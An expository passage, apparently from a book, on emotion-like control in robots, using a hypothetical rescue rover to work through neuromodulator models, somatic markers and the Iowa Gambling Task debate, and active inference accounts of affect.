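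In software, the broadcast is a shared variable, and the receptor is a line of code in each process that determines how the variable affects that process. Suppose the rover has an alarm level a between 0 and 1. The motor program multiplies its speed limit by 1 − 0.8a, and the camera program sweeps through 60 + 120a degrees. At an alarm of 0.5, the rover drives at 60% of its normal speed and the camera sweeps through 120 degrees. Neither program needs any information about what caused the alarm, and an engineer who later adds a thermal camera only has to write one more line to make it respond to the alarm. If the alarm fades gradually, all the settings return to normal together.

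### Doya's four signals

A designer still has to choose which settings to control in this way. The best-known proposal comes from the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya, who summarized it in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999) and published it in full in 2002. A learning program depends on a few settings, such as its learning rate, and a human expert usually has to find good values for each task by trial and error. Doya thought this was why most learning robots could work only in laboratories. Even primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without an expert, so he reasoned that the brain must be able to tune its own learning, which he called metalearning. He suggested that four neuromodulators do this.

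| Neuromodulator | Quantity in the learning program | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | The estimate rises more |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Choices become less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Each new experience changes the estimates more |

Dopamine is the odd one out, because the program recalculates the prediction error at every step, whereas the other three are settings. The error is

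δ = r + γV′ − V

where r is the reward just received, V is the estimated value of the situation the rover was in, and V′ is the estimated value of the one it has reached. The program then adds αδ to V. Suppose the rover values a corridor at 4 and moves to a doorway that it values at 6, with no reward on the way. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4. With α = 0.1, the corridor's value rises to 4.14.

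The inverse temperature appears in the softmax rule, which turns the values of the available actions into probabilities:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / sum of e^(βQ) over all the actions

Here Q(a) is the value of action a. If the rover can take two actions valued at 1.0 and 0.5, it chooses the better one with probability 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.92 when β is 5. When β is 0, it chooses at random.

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the rover looks. A reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.5 at a discount factor of 0.9, and 9.0 at 0.99. If the rover can have 5 points immediately instead, it takes them at 0.9 but goes for the distant reward at 0.99. A single alarm variable could raise β from 1 to 5 and lower γ from 0.99 to 0.9. An alarmed rover would then stick more to actions it has learned work well, and plan less far ahead, than a calm one.

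*Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from OIST, Doya's institute in Okinawa, gives rules of thumb for the starting values. If the goal is about n steps away, the discount factor should be about 1 − 1/n, which gives 0.9 for ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred. Averaging over the last N experiences requires a learning rate of about 1/N. Setting the discount factor very close to 1 makes learning slow, because the estimates become so large that a single reward hardly affects the prediction error.

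The settings also interfere with one another. Suppose two routes lead to rewards of 10 and 5, each ten steps away, and β stays at 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the routes are worth 3.5 and 1.7, and the rover takes the better one 85% of the time. At 0.99, they are worth 9.0 and 4.5, and it takes the better one 99% of the time. A designer who raises the discount factor only to make the rover more far-sighted therefore almost stops it from exploring. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would have a similar effect. The usual remedy is to rescale the values before applying the softmax rule.

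Doya regarded emotion as a metalearning system. Neuroscientists had mostly studied emotions as emergency programs for escaping or freezing, but he argued that their effect on learning was just as important. He attributed many mental disorders to "runaway" learning systems. He and Nicolas Schweighofer later wrote an algorithm that tuned these settings automatically and found suitable values in simulated tasks.

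### What later neuroscience has revised

Dopamine's role in the scheme has held up best. The meta-analysis *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* found that boosting dopamine increased people's learning from rewards and the vigour with which they pursued them. But dopamine does more than signal prediction errors. Avery and Krichmar note that dopamine neurons also respond to striking or new events unrelated to reward. Some responses come too soon for a prediction from the prefrontal cortex to have caused them. Animals depleted of dopamine perform worse but can still learn.

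Doya has revised the serotonin hypothesis himself. Early evidence was encouraging, since stimulating serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe, a brainstem nucleus, made mice wait longer for a reward. However, the effect was greatest when the reward was likely but its timing was uncertain, which a simple discount factor doesn't explain. The effect also depended on where serotonin was released. Stimulating its release in the orbitofrontal cortex increased waiting nearly as much as stimulating the dorsal raphe, but stimulating it in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, had no effect.

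*Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) therefore proposes that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. An animal with plenty of both can learn slowly, explore more and look further ahead. It can also base its prediction errors more on expected rewards than on immediate ones, so serotonin would affect all four quantities in the original scheme. Doya and colleagues acknowledge that many observations don't fit this idea either. In the meta-analysis of human studies, serotonin mainly promoted learning from punishment. Both serotonin and dopamine made rewards seem more worth the time or effort they required, so serotonin isn't the only chemical that promotes patience.

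Noradrenaline doesn't correspond to a single setting, because a rise in it could mean either more or less randomness. As OIST explains, researchers have linked short bursts of it to choosing the best-known option and a high background level to exploring others. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, a placebo-controlled drug study, examined a cruder kind of exploration, in which people ignore everything they have learned about the options. The softmax rule doesn't produce this, because it still favours options with higher values.

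The learning rate has the most candidate neuromodulators. Some models assign it to serotonin and others to noradrenaline. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* models it as arising from a loop between the frontal cortex and the nucleus that releases noradrenaline. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* found that methamphetamine, which acts on dopamine and noradrenaline, made people give less weight to recent prediction errors when adjusting their learning rate.

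In 2005, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan suggested a different division, in which acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. For the rover, if tapping means a survivor seven times in ten, an occasional false alarm is expected uncertainty and should hardly change its estimate. If tapping suddenly stops meaning a survivor at all, the building has probably changed, and the rover should learn quickly.

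A builder can keep Doya's scheme despite these revisions, because the softmax rule and the discount factor work mathematically whatever noradrenaline and serotonin turn out to do. But the chemical names no longer provide much evidence for the design, so it is safer to call the variables "patience" or "randomness" than to tell users that the rover has serotonin.

### A robot that avoids the light

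In *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling*, Krichmar (2013) put a small set of simulated neuromodulators into a real robot called CarlRoomba, a disc-shaped iRobot Create with a laser range finder and a small laptop. It ran in the dark in a 3.7 m² arena with a docking station in one corner and a picture on a cardboard column in the middle. Each trial lasted 240 seconds. Halfway through, the lights came on for 10 seconds, which served as a stressful event because rodents usually prefer the dark.

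The robot had four ready-made behaviours. Krichmar classed following the wall and looking for the docking station as anxious, and heading for open space and approaching an object as curious. Detecting an object activated the robot's simulated dopamine neuron, which promoted curious behaviour. A bright light activated its serotonin neuron, which promoted anxious behaviour and inhibited dopamine. A bump activated both neurons. A filter based on acetylcholine and noradrenaline reduced the effect of any event that kept recurring, so the robot soon stopped reacting to routine bumps.

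Each chemical also had a background level, which rose by 25% after a significant event and then decayed towards a baseline of 1. At each step of about a second, the level lost 1/τ of its distance from the baseline, where τ is a time constant. With τ = 50, about 9% of a rise remains after 120 seconds, roughly the time left in the trial after the light came on. With τ = 150, about 45% remains. With τ = 1, the rise disappears in one step.

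Krichmar ran the robot five times with each setting.

| Setting | Behaviour after the light |
|---|---|
| Both time constants 50 | Stayed near the walls and dock for 50 s, but by 100 s spent over half its time in the centre |
| Serotonin 150 | Stayed anxious until the trial ended |
| Serotonin 1 | Became curious again much sooner |
| Dopamine 150 | Reacted to the light, but took more risks |
| Dopamine 1 | Much more anxious |
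| No inhibition from the medial prefrontal cortex to serotonin | Anxious almost the whole time |
| No inhibition from the orbitofrontal cortex to dopamine | More curious, but still sometimes anxious |

The robot's behaviour resembles that of mice in a new enclosure, which first stay near the nest, then follow the walls and finally cross the middle. This behaviour is good evidence that a persistent internal level can organise a robot's actions for a minute or more after an event, but much weaker evidence about the brain. Krichmar chose the weights and time constants to suit a four-minute trial, ran only five trials per setting and compared the robot with rodents only qualitatively. The robot also differed from rats in one comparison. Lowering serotonin through diet made rats more anxious in an open arena, whereas lowering simulated serotonin made the robot bolder. Krichmar suggests that a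 moderate change to the robot's time constant might resolve the discrepancy, because the diet lowers rats' serotonin by only about 40%.

The experiment also didn't test whether the chemistry was better than a timer. A rule such as "stay by the wall for 80 seconds after a bright light" would produce much of the same behaviour. The chemistry has an advantage when events interact, because an interesting object can end the retreat early and a second flash can prolong it. To add these exceptions to the timer, a programmer would have to think of each one.

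High serotonin makes CarlRoomba withdraw, which is almost the opposite of its effect in Doya's later theory, where it signals ample time and resources and so encourages exploration. Anatomy may explain part of the conflict. Doya and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating the median raphe made animals more anxious, while stimulating the neighbouring dorsal raphe made them more patient. If so, a robot with a single serotonin level can't represent both effects.

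### Artificial hormones that change perception

A broadcast signal can also act earlier, by changing what the robot perceives. In the Lego robots, Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero's simulated hormone both made the less useful patches appear fainter and made the bumper less sensitive.

Suppose the rover scores each action by multiplying its need for that action by the strength of the matching cue. In this invented example, its need to charge is 0.5 and the charger's beacon has a strength of 0.4, so charging scores 0.20. Its need to search is 0.4 and a nearby doorway has a strength of 0.8, so searching scores 0.32 and the rover keeps searching. If a hormone that rises as the battery runs down then halves the strength of the doorway cue, the score for searching falls to 0.16 and the rover heads for the charger.

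The designer could have got the same result by raising the need to charge above 0.8, but then the controller's record of the battery level would be false. The hormone doesn't alter that record, but it makes the rover worse at detecting doorways, including one with a person behind it. In a robot that must report survivors even when it can't help them, the hormone should weaken the cues used for choosing actions but not those used for reporting.

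### Frustration and boredom in a visual search

Events in the outside world triggered both CarlRoomba's chemistry and the Lego robots' second hormone. An internal state can also arise from how well the robot is doing. For *Emotional metacontrol of attention*, Belkaid, Cuperlier and Gaussier (2017) built a robot with a rotating camera and a simple arm, and taught it to recognise three toys. It had to move its arm one way for a Dalek, the other way for Minnie Mouse, and ignore Darth Maul. The camera turned towards whatever stood out most. Minnie stood out most and the Dalek least, so the robot tended to overlook the Dalek when either of the other toys was beside it.

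The robot learned to predict what it would normally see while acting, and treated its average prediction error as novelty, N. A fall in novelty counted as progress, P, and a rise as regress, R. From these it calculated two states:

frustration = γ × previous frustration + b₁N + b₂R − b₃P

boredom = γ × previous boredom + (1 − γ) − b₁N − b₃P

In these equations, γ is the share of each state that persists from one update to the next, and the b terms are fixed weights. Frustration builds up when things stay unfamiliar or get worse, and boredom builds up when nothing is new. Each state then passes through an S-shaped function that exaggerates differences, so 0.3 becomes 0.08 and 0.7 becomes 0.92. The sum of the results inhibits whatever the camera is looking at, which lets the robot turn to something else.

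Belkaid and colleagues tested three pairs of toys, running 16 trials per pair with the emotional mechanism and 16 without, and stopped each trial after 30 seconds. Across all 96 trials, the mechanism made no detectable difference to how soon the robot moved its arm (p = 0.81), but this measure counted wrong movements as well as right ones. In trials with the Dalek, the mechanism clearly improved responses to it (p < 0.01). It made no significant difference for Minnie (p = 0.07), which stood out anyway. The robot also moved its head significantly more with the mechanism.

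Boredom had mixed effects. When the Dalek and Minnie were both present, it led the robot to find one after the other. When Minnie was with Darth Maul, it made the robot look away from the right answer and stop the correct movement, without any benefit. A rover that has found a survivor should not leave out of boredom, so the designer would have to suppress boredom until a rescuer takes over.

Belkaid and colleagues compared their robot with one that had no way to stop staring. A simpler alternative is habituation, in which anything the camera looks at gradually becomes less attractive. They argue that habituation works like an arbitrary timer, whereas their mechanism can let the robot look longer at an object that takes longer to deal with. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The study therefore shows that a robot can get unstuck by judging its own progress. It is weaker evidence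 about broadcasting, because the signal affected only visual attention.

### Must emotional control be diffuse?

The physicist Claudius Gros makes the much stronger claim that a machine has true synthetic emotions only if they act diffusely. He argues that an animal has too little information, computing power and time to work out which action would maximise its success over a lifetime. Emotions let it use general strategies instead, as when a wandering tribe settles in a place that looks welcoming without estimating how much game it could hunt there. In the brain, emotions go together with the release of neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond instead of making them fire. Gros concludes that an artificial emotion must work the same way.

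To make this precise, he describes a neuron whose output is

1 / (1 + e^−(gr − θ))

where r is its total input, g is its gain and θ is its threshold. Control is "cognitive" if the controlling signal adds to the input, and "modulatory" if it changes the gain or the threshold. It is "diffusive" if it changes them for a whole group of neurons without singling any out.

Suppose a crack detector in the rover has a gain of 1 and a threshold of 2. Its output is 0.12 with no sign of a crack (r = 0) and 0.27 with faint signs (r = 1). If an alarm adds 1 to the input, the outputs rise to 0.27 and 0.50, so the detector responds to a bare wall as strongly as it used to respond to a faint crack. If the alarm doubles the gain instead, the output for a bare wall stays at 0.12 and the output for a faint crack rises to 0.50. Changing the gain makes the detector more sensitive to faint cracks without increasing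 its response to bare walls, which is a good practical reason to prefer it.

The distinction between modulatory and cognitive changes doesn't hold for the threshold, though. Lowering the threshold by 1 gives exactly the same outputs as adding 1 to the input, so the same change counts as either one depending on how the programmer writes it. There is also less reason to use a diffuse signal in software. In the brain, a few thousand cells have to broadcast because they can't address billions of targets individually, but a program can easily send every process its own value.

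Another objection is that a system can adjust its behaviour quickly without a diffuse modulatory signal, as an experiment described by OIST shows. Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one whose activity feeds back into itself, on many tasks with different reward probabilities. The trained network adapted to new probabilities even though its connection weights no longer changed, because its ongoing activity held information about the task. In Gros's terms this is purely cognitive control, although Gros could reply that such a network has no motives of its own.

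Motives are the other half of Gros's theory. *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (Gros, 2009) distinguishes emotions from ordinary regulation by their preferred level of activity. The system receives a reward when the activity moves towards that level and a punishment when it moves away, much as in the drive formula. For example, a robot could become "bored" if its process for recognising new inputs was idle for too long and "stressed" if that process never stopped. Gros admits that there was no direct clinical evidence for this. He still concludes that advanced cognitive systems without diffusive emotional control are unlikely to exist, partly because nobody knew of another route, which is a weak reason to think one unlikely.

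Preferred levels can also be dangerous. If the rover's preferred alarm level is 0.2 and the building is calm, it can earn a reward by driving towards loose masonry. A designer should therefore set the preferred alarm level to zero and use a separate variable, such as the amount of new ground covered, to keep the rover active.

### Three chemicals and eight emotions

In 2012, Hugo Lövheim proposed that three neuromodulators could account for all the basic emotions. He drew a cube with serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline as its axes, so that each corner represents a different combination of low and high levels. He assigned each corner one of the eight innate emotions listed by the psychologist Silvan Tomkins. Joy, for instance, has high serotonin and dopamine and low noradrenaline.

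The cube attracts programmers because it turns any emotion into three numbers. *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems* (Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues, 2016) links the cube's axes to a computer's resources. In this scheme, dopamine and serotonin make the processors work harder, and noradrenaline concentrates computing power and memory on the current task.

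The evidence for the cube is thin. Lövheim fitted a list of emotions to existing knowledge about three chemicals, and did not measure those chemicals in people experiencing each emotion. Some corners are odd. Fear, for example, has low noradrenaline, although Lövheim himself links noradrenaline to stress, anxiety and the fight-or-flight response. The cube also gives each chemical a single level across the brain, which conflicts with evidence that serotonin neurons send different signals to different brain regions. Doya and colleagues describe an experiment in which an unpleasant stimulus reduced activity in the serotonin neurons that project to the orbitofrontal cortex but increased it in those that project to the amygdala.

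Vallverdú and colleagues tested the cube's dopamine axis in a simulation of the circuit that links the substantia nigra with the striatum and cortex. They released dopamine 400 milliseconds into a one-second run, and neurons in the thalamus and motor cortex fired more until about 550 milliseconds into the run. They took this as confirmation of their approach, but they had built the circuit from published accounts in which dopamine has this effect, and the simulation contained no emotion to compare with the cube. A designer can still use three broadcast variables, but has no good reason to expect the cube's eight corners to behave like eight emotions.

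### Time constants, oscillation and states that never fade

An internal state can fade too soon to have much effect, or last so long that it keeps the rover from its work. CarlRoomba showed both problems when Krichmar changed only the serotonin time constant. A sensible first step in choosing the rover's time constants is to measure how long each danger usually lasts. If loose masonry normally settles within a minute, a time constant of 50 seconds leaves about 30% of the alarm by then. A gas leak can last for hours, so it needs a separate state that decays more slowly.

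A state can oscillate when it changes the signal that caused it. Suppose vibration alarms the rover, but most of the vibration comes from its own wheels. Each second, the rover sets its alarm to 0.9 times its current speed, and then sets its speed to 1 minus the alarm. If the rover starts at its full speed of 1, the alarm goes to 0.9, then 0.09, then 0.82, and the rover alternates between moving slowly and moving fast. If the alarm moves only a fifth of the way towards its new value each second, it settles smoothly at about 0.47. Belkaid and colleagues avoided a similar problem by updating the inhibition only every 8 seconds, while the robot analysed ten images a second. Otherwise the camera would have swung back and forth too quickly for the robot to recognise anything.

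With a slowed alarm, a rover under falling masonry would reach only a fifth of its full alarm level in the first second. Letting the level jump up at once and fall slowly, as CarlRoomba's background levels did, solves this. The rover should also subtract the vibration that its wheels are known to cause, so that its own driving doesn't raise the alarm level.

New events can also keep a state from ever fading. In CarlRoomba's equations, each significant event multiplies the background level by 1.25. With a time constant of 50 steps, events every 12 seconds or less raise the level faster than it decays, so it grows without limit. With a time constant of 150, events every 34 seconds are enough. The filter for repeated events makes this less likely, but each kind of event has its own filter, and a collapsing building produces many kinds of events.

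The growth is easy to miss because the neuron's output can't exceed 1. The hidden level may have climbed to 10 while the output just looks high. After the last event, the level takes about 110 seconds to fall back to 2. Control engineers call this hidden build-up "wind-up" and prevent it by capping the level. They should also record the level itself in the rover's logs, not just its effects.

Decay alone may not be enough to end the state. When Krichmar cut the inhibition from the medial prefrontal cortex, CarlRoomba stayed anxious even with the normal time constant, because the serotonin system received no signal that the robot had responded to the light. The rover needs an equivalent signal. CarlRoomba's inhibition began as soon as the robot chose an anxious behaviour, whether or not the danger had passed. A better trigger for the rover would be a clear view from its thermal camera after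 it has retreated.

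## Using signals from the body to make decisions

An alarm broadcast through the whole controller makes the rover more careful everywhere, but it doesn't help the rover choose between three routes to the same room. To choose, the rover needs a separate signal for each route. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who later argued alongside Kingson Man for giving robots vulnerable bodies, proposed that people get such signals from their own bodies. In his theory, experience ties a bodily signal, called a somatic marker, to an option, and the signal then biases the person for or against it.

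### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

Damasio based the idea on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or to its connections with the amygdala. *Emotions: a Bridge Between Nature and Society?* (Ventura, 2009) describes these patients as scoring normally on intelligence tests but failing at everyday decisions. One patient who had to choose a date for his next appointment kept weighing the pros and cons of each option and couldn't decide in a useful amount of time. The patients also made poor investments and usually lost their jobs.

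According to Damasio, they lacked a way to rule options out. When something painful happens, the brain stores a link between the situation and the state the body was in. When a person later considers an action that could lead to the same situation, the brain re-creates part of that state as a marker. A negative marker works as an alarm and a positive one as an incentive, so reasoning can concentrate on the options that are left. The brain can re-create the state by actually changing the body (the "body loop") or by activating only its representation of the body (the "as-if body loop"). *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, describes the as-if body loop as more common.

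### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa devised a card game to measure the problem. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes the rules. A player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks. Every card wins the player some money, but some cards also carry a loss. The player doesn't know how the losses are distributed, or that the game ends after 100 cards. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the number of losses in each deck.

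| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In a 1997 experiment, the group stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew, and measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, in the five seconds before each choice. Healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks, and began to prefer the good ones, during what the group called the pre-hunch period, which ran on average from about the 10th card to the 50th. They then had a hunch about which decks were bad, and from about the 80th card most of them were confident about every deck. Patients with ventromedial damage never developed the anticipatory sweating and kept choosing badly, including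 several who had worked out which decks were bad.

### What the players knew

The group had only asked players to say everything they knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that such open questions missed much of what players knew. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, they put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. On the questionnaire, students rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would keep if they could use only one.

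When Maia and McClelland asked players the original questions, they replicated the 1997 study's statistically significant results. When they used the questionnaire, most players could identify one of the best decks at the first interruption, after 20 cards. At every interruption, more players knew a good strategy than followed one. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 study's most striking claim, that players make good choices before they have even a hunch, hadn't reached statistical significance.

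Maia and McClelland judged which decks were best by what each player had seen so far, because the $100 decks do pay better at the start. Their figures therefore don't show when players realised that the $50 decks were the good ones. In a second paper (2005), they checked this and found that at least 80% of players knew by the 50th card, about when the Iowa group's hunch period began.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the theory holds that an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps turn knowledge into action, and that it was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. Losing that signal would explain why patients who know the right decks still choose the wrong ones. They also asked why these patients didn't sweat, if sweating merely reflects what a person knows. Maia and McClelland had suggested that the damage could cut the paths from knowledge to both behaviour and the sweat glands.

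Neither side had measured both detailed knowledge and sweating in the same players. Fernie and Tunney (2013) did this in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, questioning players after every ten cards and recording their skin conductance, a measure of sweating. Learning followed the emergence of knowledge but not a difference in sweating between good and bad choices.

Two other experiments, which Maia and McClelland cite, seem to me more damaging. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results. Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks varied most, and players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks. The sweating may have reflected uncertainty, though the Iowa group replied that it could reflect a negative marker in the original game and a positive one in the changed version. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered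 the cards so that the $100 decks no longer looked better at first. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people, although they should still have lacked markers. They may have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. Bechara and colleagues answer that abandoning it requires a "stop" signal, which they consider a somatic marker, but this makes the theory harder to test.

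The patients' difficulties show that knowing which option is better isn't enough to make someone choose it. But the card game results can all be explained without assuming that the missing signal passes through the body. A designer can borrow the idea of markers if it is useful, without claiming that people need markers to decide.

### Storing a bodily outcome with each route

To turn a marker into code, a programmer needs four steps:

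1. After the rover takes a route, store what the route did to its body, such as the heat added to the motor and the charge used.
2. When the same route, or a similar one, comes up again, recall that record before any detailed planning.
3. Calculate how much the route would raise the drive, and discard it if the rise is too large.
4. Plan in detail with the routes that remain, and update the record after the trip.

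Suppose the rover's charge is 0.6, with a set point of 0.8, and its motor temperature is 0.4, with a set point of 0.3. It hears tapping, and it has previously taken three routes like the ones ahead. The marker is the change in the drive with the sign reversed, so a bad route, which raises the drive, gets a negative number. The last column repeats the calculation with the motor already hot, at 0.7.

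| Route | Heat added | Charge used | Marker, cool motor | Marker, hot motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairwell | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Duct | 0 | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

If the rover discards any route with a marker below −0.2, it rejects the stairwell immediately. If detailed planning takes 4 seconds per route, the rover then needs 8 seconds instead of 12. This saving is small, but with 30 possible routes, 25 of them below the threshold, planning would take 20 seconds instead of two minutes. If every route falls below the threshold, the rover should keep the least bad one. Otherwise it would be unable to choose, like the patient with the appointment.

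### Is a marker just a learned value?

An ordinary reinforcement learner combines everything about a route into one number. Suppose the expected reward for finding people is 0.8 for the stairwell and 0.4 for each of the other two routes. Adding the cool-motor markers gives 0.47 for the stairwell, 0.34 for the corridor and 0.28 for the duct, so the ordinary learner chooses the stairwell. The rover with markers has already discarded the stairwell, which helps if the stairs would wreck the motor but is a serious fault if someone is trapped at the top. Bechara and colleagues note that on some tasks patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people. The designer should therefore have the rover return a discarded route to planning when there is strong evidence of a survivor.

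The table also shows that the corridor has a better marker than the duct when the motor is cool, but a worse one when it is hot. The rover ranks the routes correctly without having tried either with a hot motor, because it stored physical changes rather than a rating of each route. An ordinary learner could also take motor temperature into account, but it would normally need experience with both a cool and a hot motor. In engineering terms, a marker is a small predictive model of the body plus a rule for discarding options.

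The rover could use a body loop, for example by warming its motor slightly while considering a route and reading the result back from the sensor, but it doesn't need to. Maia and McClelland cite Rolls's argument that a brain that chose this way would be noisy and inefficient, since the ventromedial cortex also has a direct connection to the striatum, which helps select actions. A body loop would have the same problems in the rover. The cool-motor markers of the corridor and duct differ by only 0.06. If each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rover would put the two in the wrong order about a third of the time. The as-if loop is just the calculation, so it has no such error.

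A program with no body can also play the card game. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* prints a schedule in which deck B's large loss comes on the ninth card. A learner that starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 values deck B at 57 and deck D at 28 after eight cards from each. The loss lowers deck B's value to −64, and deck B would need eight more winning cards to overtake deck D. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would need only four. Real patients behave rather like the learner with the higher rate. Bechara and colleagues report that patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner. They also report that, in a mathematical model of the patients' choices, the latest outcome had more influence than the whole history.

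This makes a plain learner the obvious baseline for any robot with markers. Ventura lists several programs that combine emotion with decision-making, including an "emotion-based agent" that he and Carlos Pinto-Ferreira introduced in 1998 and later agents of this kind by Maçãs and Custódio, but he gives no comparison that shows whether emotion improved their choices. A convincing test would compare the rover with at least an ordinary learner that has motor temperature and charge among its inputs, and the same rover with its bodily records shuffled between routes. The shuffled version is needed because discarding routes at random also saves planning time.

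### Working out what a bodily signal means

Damasio's theory starts from the bodily signal and explains how it affects a choice. Barrett and the neuroscientist Anil Seth ask how the brain interprets the signal. In their account, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense from the heart, lungs and gut, and infers the hidden causes of these sensations from the difference between its predictions and the signals it receives. Researchers call this interoceptive inference. *Metacognitive Feelings* summarises the most recent version as the view that emotion emerges from regulating the body's internal variables. For Barrett, according to *Affect, desire and interpretation*, feeling good or bad is a low-resolution sensation of the body's state. The nervous system changes that state to prepare for action, so the feeling partly reflects what the body is getting ready to do.

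The rover faces the same problem when its motor temperature rises quickly. The cause could be hard driving or a fire behind the wall. Suppose that, based on past trips, the chance is 80% for hard driving and 20% for a fire. Suppose also that the temperature rises this fast in 10% of cases of hard driving and 60% of cases of fire. Hard driving then gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and fire gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the chance of a fire is now 0.12 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 60%.

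A rover that regulated only its temperature might stop to rest when it got hot. That would help after it climbed a steep ramp but would be disastrous beside a fire. On the predictive account, fear includes both interpreting the heat as a threat and preparing to leave, so it isn't a separate reaction that follows the interpretation.

*Simulating Emotions* implemented part of this idea in a simulated agent that infers its own emotional state and learns emotion concepts. The rover's two explanations are much cruder because the designer supplied them.

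### Active inference in plain terms

Active inference extends this approach from perception to action. It comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that the brain minimises free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly its model accounts for sensory signals. *Active Inference Through Energy Minimization in Multimodal Affective Human–Robot Interaction* explains that the brain can do this by changing its beliefs to fit the signals or by acting to change the signals.

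In this scheme, goals take the form of predictions. The rover's model predicts a motor temperature of 44 °C, so a reading of 80 °C is an error. The rover could remove the error by changing its prediction to 80 °C, but the designer makes the prediction of 44 °C very hard to revise, so the rover has to cool the motor instead.

The rover chooses between plans by scoring each one on how close it should bring the rover to the predicted states and how much uncertainty it should remove. If the rover can't tell a fire from its own heat, pointing the thermal camera at the wall scores well, even though this doesn't cool anything. If its model includes the right possibilities, an active inference agent looks for the information it lacks instead of exploring at random.

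### Feeling good as confidence in one's plans

*Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) connects free energy to feeling good or bad by defining valence, the positive or negative side of emotion, as the rate at which free energy falls. If free energy drops from 10 to 7 in a second, valence is +3, and if it rises back to 10 in the next second, valence is −3. This has the same form as the homeostatic reward, which is the fall in the drive. The paper also uses whether the change is speeding up or slowing down to distinguish states such as hope, fear, disappointment and relief. Negative valence raises the learning rate, because it means that the agent's expectations keep turning out wrong.

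In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) connected valence with action instead. Their agent keeps an estimate, called subjective fitness, of how far it can trust its own model of what to do. The agent receives a positive "affective charge" when evidence raises this estimate and a negative one when evidence lowers it. It infers from these changes whether it is in a good or bad state, and uses that to set its confidence before the next choice.

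A rule much simpler than the paper's equations shows the effect. Suppose the rover's confidence c is a running estimate of how often its plans work, starting at 0.8 with a learning rate of 0.2. A success adds 0.04 and a failure subtracts 0.16, so an unexpected failure changes c more than an expected success. After three failures in a row, c is 0.41. If the inverse temperature β is 5c, and the usual route is worth 0.5 more than the alternative, the rover takes the usual route 88% of the time before the failures and 74% afterwards. It tries the alternative more often without being told why the usual route failed.

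Hesp and colleagues tested their full model on a simulated agent in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. The agent first had to learn the context that determined where to go, and the researchers then reversed that context. Throughout, the agent inferred its own valence and used it to adjust its confidence. The researchers present this as a first step that demonstrates the model's "face validity", and leave fitting it to behaviour and brain recordings for later work. The simulation shows that the equations do what their designers intended, but it can't show that people's moods work this way.

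Feeling good or bad seems unlikely to consist only of confidence in action, though confidence may be part of it. For example, a patient in a dentist's chair may have no doubt that sitting still is the best thing to do, but the procedure still hurts.

*Sophisticated Affective Inference* (Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) describes a model closer to Damasio's idea, in which a simulated agent's affect changes while it imagines future events. A rover built this way could get a negative signal from just considering the stairwell, as Damasio's theory requires, but the signal would come from a prediction about its plans instead of a record of past damage.

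### What has reached robots

Work on robots has so far used parts of active inference other than this account of affect. *Active Inference Through Energy Minimization* applies the theory to a robot's attention as it interacts with people, and the emotions involved are the person's. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, describe 2024 work in which Matsumura and colleagues used active inference to help robots navigate around one another. Albarracin and colleagues' own agents, which give weight to a partner's outcomes, exist only in simulation. The designers set that weight by hand, so it doesn't arise from the agents' own needs.

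Valenzo and colleagues propose a design that builders could try sooner, in which a robot compares how fast its prediction error is falling with how fast it expected the error to fall. The resulting emotion would lead it to continue or switch tasks. Suppose the rover expects to halve its uncertainty about a sound's location every 20 seconds. If its uncertainty has dropped by only a tenth after a minute, it should move somewhere else and listen again. The nearest physical example is probably Belkaid and colleagues' camera robot, which grew frustrated when it stopped making progress, although it didn't use active inference.

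### Explaining everything after the fact

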